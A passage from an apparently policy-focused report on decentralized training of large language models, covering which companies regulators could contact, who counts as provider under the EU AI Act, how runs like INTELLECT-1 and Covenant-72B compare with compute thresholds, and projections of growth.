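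Kryś and colleagues are more definite about export controls. They argue that controls on chips remain relevant because low-communication training changes how developers can combine GPUs, but not how many they need. The supply record supports this. They also propose that the controls pay more attention to GPU memory speed and to the equipment that links GPUs inside a server, which are two of the main advantages that the eight-GPU servers in these runs had over home machines.

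### Whom a regulator could contact

INTELLECT-1 never had more than 14 servers and Covenant-72B averaged about 24 active ones, so the number of parties involved was small. Four kinds of company stood between a contributor's money and a finished model:

| Point of contact | Useful information | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Data, design, total compute, sometimes contributors' names | Subject to EU duties above 10²³ operations |
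| Hosting company or marketplace | Who paid for which GPUs, and for how long | Keeps billing records. A US duty to report very large clusters ended in January 2025 |
| Storage or network company | Which accounts took part | No rule specific to AI training among those described here |
| Chip seller | Which data centers bought the servers | US licence rules, extended on 19 November 2026 |

Hosting companies already collect much of what a regulator would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates their billing and technical records as usable for monitoring today. These records include GPU type, hours used and network speed.

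Each cloud company sees only its own customers, and one contributor's share of a run looks unremarkable. Arcee AI's 8,200 GPU-hours, probably the best-documented contribution to any of these runs, come to about 1.2 × 10²² operations at 40% of an H100's peak speed. That is less than 1/800 of the 10²⁵-operation threshold for the EU's strictest duties. A cloud company watching for customers near that threshold would have had no reason to notice Arcee AI.

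The former US reporting rule would have missed these runs too. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, cloud companies had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s had a combined peak of about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 1/900 of the threshold, and its servers exchanged results at 4 gigabits a second or less. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

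Technical monitoring has similar limits. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the accuracy falls when a run uses several cloud companies. Electricity use alone is an even less precise measure. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Covenant-72B's active servers together would have used about 8,200 a day, but each would have used only about 340, and nobody has published their locations.

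Hosts are therefore more useful to a regulator who already knows about a run. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's own marketplace should have records of who rented the servers and which companies offered them. Identifying the hosts for Covenant-72B would take more work, because Covenant AI dealt with account numbers and never needed to know who held them. Cloudflare hosted each participant's storage and presumably had billing details for all the accounts. A regulator could have used those details to contact each account holder and ask where the server was.

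The revoked order had also required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). As introduced, the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, which suggests that the companies had no general duty to report such misuse at the time.

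The November rule goes further. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

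This is hard to apply to a pooled run for two reasons. First, one rented server with eight GPUs may well not be "significant", even if the whole run is. Second, the host knows who is renting the server but may not know whose model it is helping to train. If an American sponsor rented a server and donated the time to a run with a Chinese operator, the words "to or for" might cover it, but the host would have to know about the donation.

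The operator is the easiest party to find, because all the large runs described here had one that announced itself. In the EU, it is also the party with the clearest duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers three weeks later. The office can also evaluate models, ask for changes or a withdrawal from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK relies on voluntary cooperation, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

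### Who counts as the developer

Even when seventy accounts train a model together, it is usually fairly simple to identify who is legally responsible for it under European law. The responsible party is the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Giving the model away also counts as putting it on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

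The European Commission says that when different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case. A website that only hosts the files is not the provider.

The provider would be Prime Intellect for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant AI for Covenant-72B, because each designed and coordinated its run and published the result under its own name. Consilience is slightly less clear, because Nous Research ran the training and the Psyche Foundation published the weights. Hugging Face would only be the host in all three cases. The Commission gives no example in which supplying computing power makes someone a provider, so a person who rented a server for a week to contribute to INTELLECT-1 probably took on no duties under these rules.

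A contributor could become a provider later by training the model further and publishing the result. Every node in these runs held the full model, so a contributor could have kept a copy. The Commission's rough test is whether the new training used more than a third as much compute as the original. For Covenant-72B, that threshold would be 1.6 × 10²³ operations, nearly three times INTELLECT-1's total.

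Teutonic, the contest that replaced Templar on Bittensor, is a harder case because each improvement came from one miner working alone. But somebody still wrote the rules and published the finished model under a name, and that party is the natural candidate for provider. The law would be very hard to apply only if a network had no coordinator and sold access to a model it had never published. The Commission could then treat the network as the provider, but it would have no legal entity to notify or fine.

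(The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.)

### How the runs compare with legal thresholds

The European Commission normally considers a model that can generate language to be a general-purpose model if its training used more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

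| Run | Operations | Compared with 10²³ | Below 10²⁵ by | Below 10²⁶ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | Below | 390 times | 3,900 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Below | 167 times | 1,667 times |
| Consilience | 2.9 × 10²³ | Above | 35 times | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Above | 21 times | 208 times |

(The figure for Consilience uses the 1.2 trillion tokens that Lidin and colleagues give.)

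All four runs were far below the two higher thresholds, the ones usually discussed in policy debates. But Consilience and Covenant-72B were above the lowest threshold, so European law may already apply to them.

Consilience might be exempt on other grounds. The Commission makes an exception for models that exceed the threshold but can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and Consilience scored no better than chance on MMLU.

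Covenant AI can't use that excuse for Covenant-72B, which scored 67.1%. The model came out after August 2025, when the duties for new models began, so Covenant AI would have had to comply from the day of publication if it offered the model in Europe as part of its business. The duties are light. Anyone may download, use and change the weights, so the model probably qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption, which removes the need to write technical documentation for officials or appoint a representative in the EU. A provider that qualifies must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

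Pluralis plans to build models whose full weights nobody can extract. These models would not qualify for this exemption, which requires the provider to make the weights public. Although Pluralis's design would be the hardest to control, it would therefore bring more paperwork than Covenant AI's.

Spreading a run among many contributors doesn't lower its official compute total. When someone combines several sets of weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. Twenty nodes that each performed 5 × 10²³ operations would together reach 10²⁵.

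How compute is counted matters more for reinforcement learning. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights. In INTELLECT-2 the trusted trainers made those changes, so the four-fifths of the compute used to generate answers would arguably not count. However, a provider testing a model against the 10²⁵ threshold must also count the compute used to generate training data, including discarded data, unless the data are public. A volunteer project like SYNTHETIC-2 could then help to train a model without adding to the model's official total, as long as the operator published all the answers.

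Somebody also has to calculate the total, and Ansari points out that the rules rely on developers' own figures. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% and offers two ways of making them. One multiplies the number of GPUs, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Prime Intellect could have done this for INTELLECT-1. Covenant AI never inspected its participants' machines, so it would have had to use the other method, which counts six operations per parameter per token, with an estimated token count. An error of 30% hardly matters for a model 21 times below the threshold, but it could put a model close to the threshold on the wrong side.

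The Commission can also place a model in the highest category because of its abilities or its effect on the market, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What public runs can't show about hidden ones

All of this evidence comes from groups that wanted publicity because it brought them contributors, investors or both. Prime Intellect put up a dashboard and thanked its sponsors, Nous Research showed its sites on a map, and Covenant AI used a public blockchain. A group that wanted to avoid notice would do none of these things, so the record is close to useless for estimating how many such groups exist or how easily anyone could find them.

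Regulators also depend partly on the goodwill of their points of contact. Prime Intellect would probably answer a regulator's letter, but a hostile operator might ignore it. If that operator were in a country that refused to help, a foreign regulator would have to rely on hosting companies and chip controls, which are weaker tools because each host sees only a small part of the run.

Covenant-72B took roughly 260,000 GPU-hours on B200s or similar chips, counting only the work that entered the model. A secret run of the same size and efficiency would need as many, and someone would have to buy or rent the machines and power them.

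At the scale of public runs so far, a group would gain little secrecy by spreading its machines out. INTELLECT-1's 112 GPUs would have fit in a small part of one data center, where a single customer could have rented them without crossing any of the thresholds above. Spreading them over three continents involved more companies and contracts, and meant that more people knew about the run. The concern that Kryś and colleagues raise about dividing runs into small parts applies mainly to much larger runs, which would attract attention if everything were rented in one place. No public run has been that large, so there is no evidence on how well operators could hide one or how well authorities could detect it.

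### If the supply grows

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for the largest conventional runs was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that they would, and did not expect them to catch up this decade.

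Legal thresholds stay where they are, though, while the largest companies keep moving ahead. A decentralized run could cross 10²⁵ operations long before it caught up with anyone. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the time from Covenant-72B to a threshold T is

years = ln(T / 4.8 × 10²³) / ln(g).

| Growth per year | Years to 10²⁵ | Years to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times, Epoch AI's long-run estimate | 1.0 | 1.8 |
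| 5 to 8 times, the rate from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B | 1.5 to 1.9 | 2.6 to 3.3 |

The slower rate comes from only two runs, but they were much larger than the early volunteer projects at the start of Epoch AI's trend. Covenant-72B finished between December 2025 and March 2026, so at Epoch AI's rate a run would reach 10²⁵ operations between about December 2026 and spring 2027.

The 2026 record gives no sign that the largest public runs are still growing. Pluralis-8B was less than a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect had moved its training to its own cluster, Covenant AI had left Bittensor, and the contest that followed on Bittensor produced a model of 8.6 billion parameters. The largest public run appears not to have grown for most of a year, though growth may resume.

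The operators have planned larger runs. Nous Research's original plan for Consilience came to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost half the EU's upper threshold. The trillion-parameter model that Steeves announced for Bittensor would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations if every parameter were active for every token and the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. That would exceed both the EU's upper threshold and California's.

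Epoch AI may also have overestimated how much hardware was available. It put the throughput of Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times less than the largest data centers. But Covenant-72B's training used 4.8 × 10²³ operations over 80 days, an average of only about 7 × 10¹⁶ a second, which is more than 4,000 times less than the largest data centers. Even at their full rated speed, 195 B200s would reach only about half of Epoch AI's figure. The reason for the difference is unclear.

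Reaching 10²⁵ operations in 80 days at Covenant-72B's efficiency would take about 500 active servers, or 4,000 GPUs. At the prices above, renting them would cost $23 million to $54 million, or roughly $280,000 to $680,000 a day. With TAO at $180, the miners on all of Bittensor's subnets together earned about $270,000 a day after December 2025. To pay for such a run, the network would need a higher token price, a longer training period or another source of money.

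More nodes would also produce a weaker model for the same compute. In tests, going from one node to eight reduced effective compute by a factor of 1.5, which Epoch AI extrapolates to a factor of 6 at 10,000 nodes. By the same rule, the reduction at 500 nodes would be a factor of about 3.4, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 3 × 10²⁴. These estimates go far beyond the eight nodes tested, and larger nodes or better methods could make the reduction smaller.

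Epoch AI is more optimistic about long-term supply. It estimates that Bitcoin miners use about $30 billion in equipment and buildings, and that the same sum spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Based on this and other comparisons, it thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It concludes that decentralized training limits what governments can regulate, at least where enforcement relies on large data centers.

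That conclusion depends on where the new machines would be. A network of 500 rented servers would give regulators more hosts to deal with, but the hosts would still be companies with addresses and customer records. Bitcoin mining itself takes place largely in industrial facilities. Folding@home is the closest comparison to countless private machines. At the efficiency shown on Pluralis's dashboard, even that network would have needed about 250 days at peak membership to reach the EU's upper threshold.
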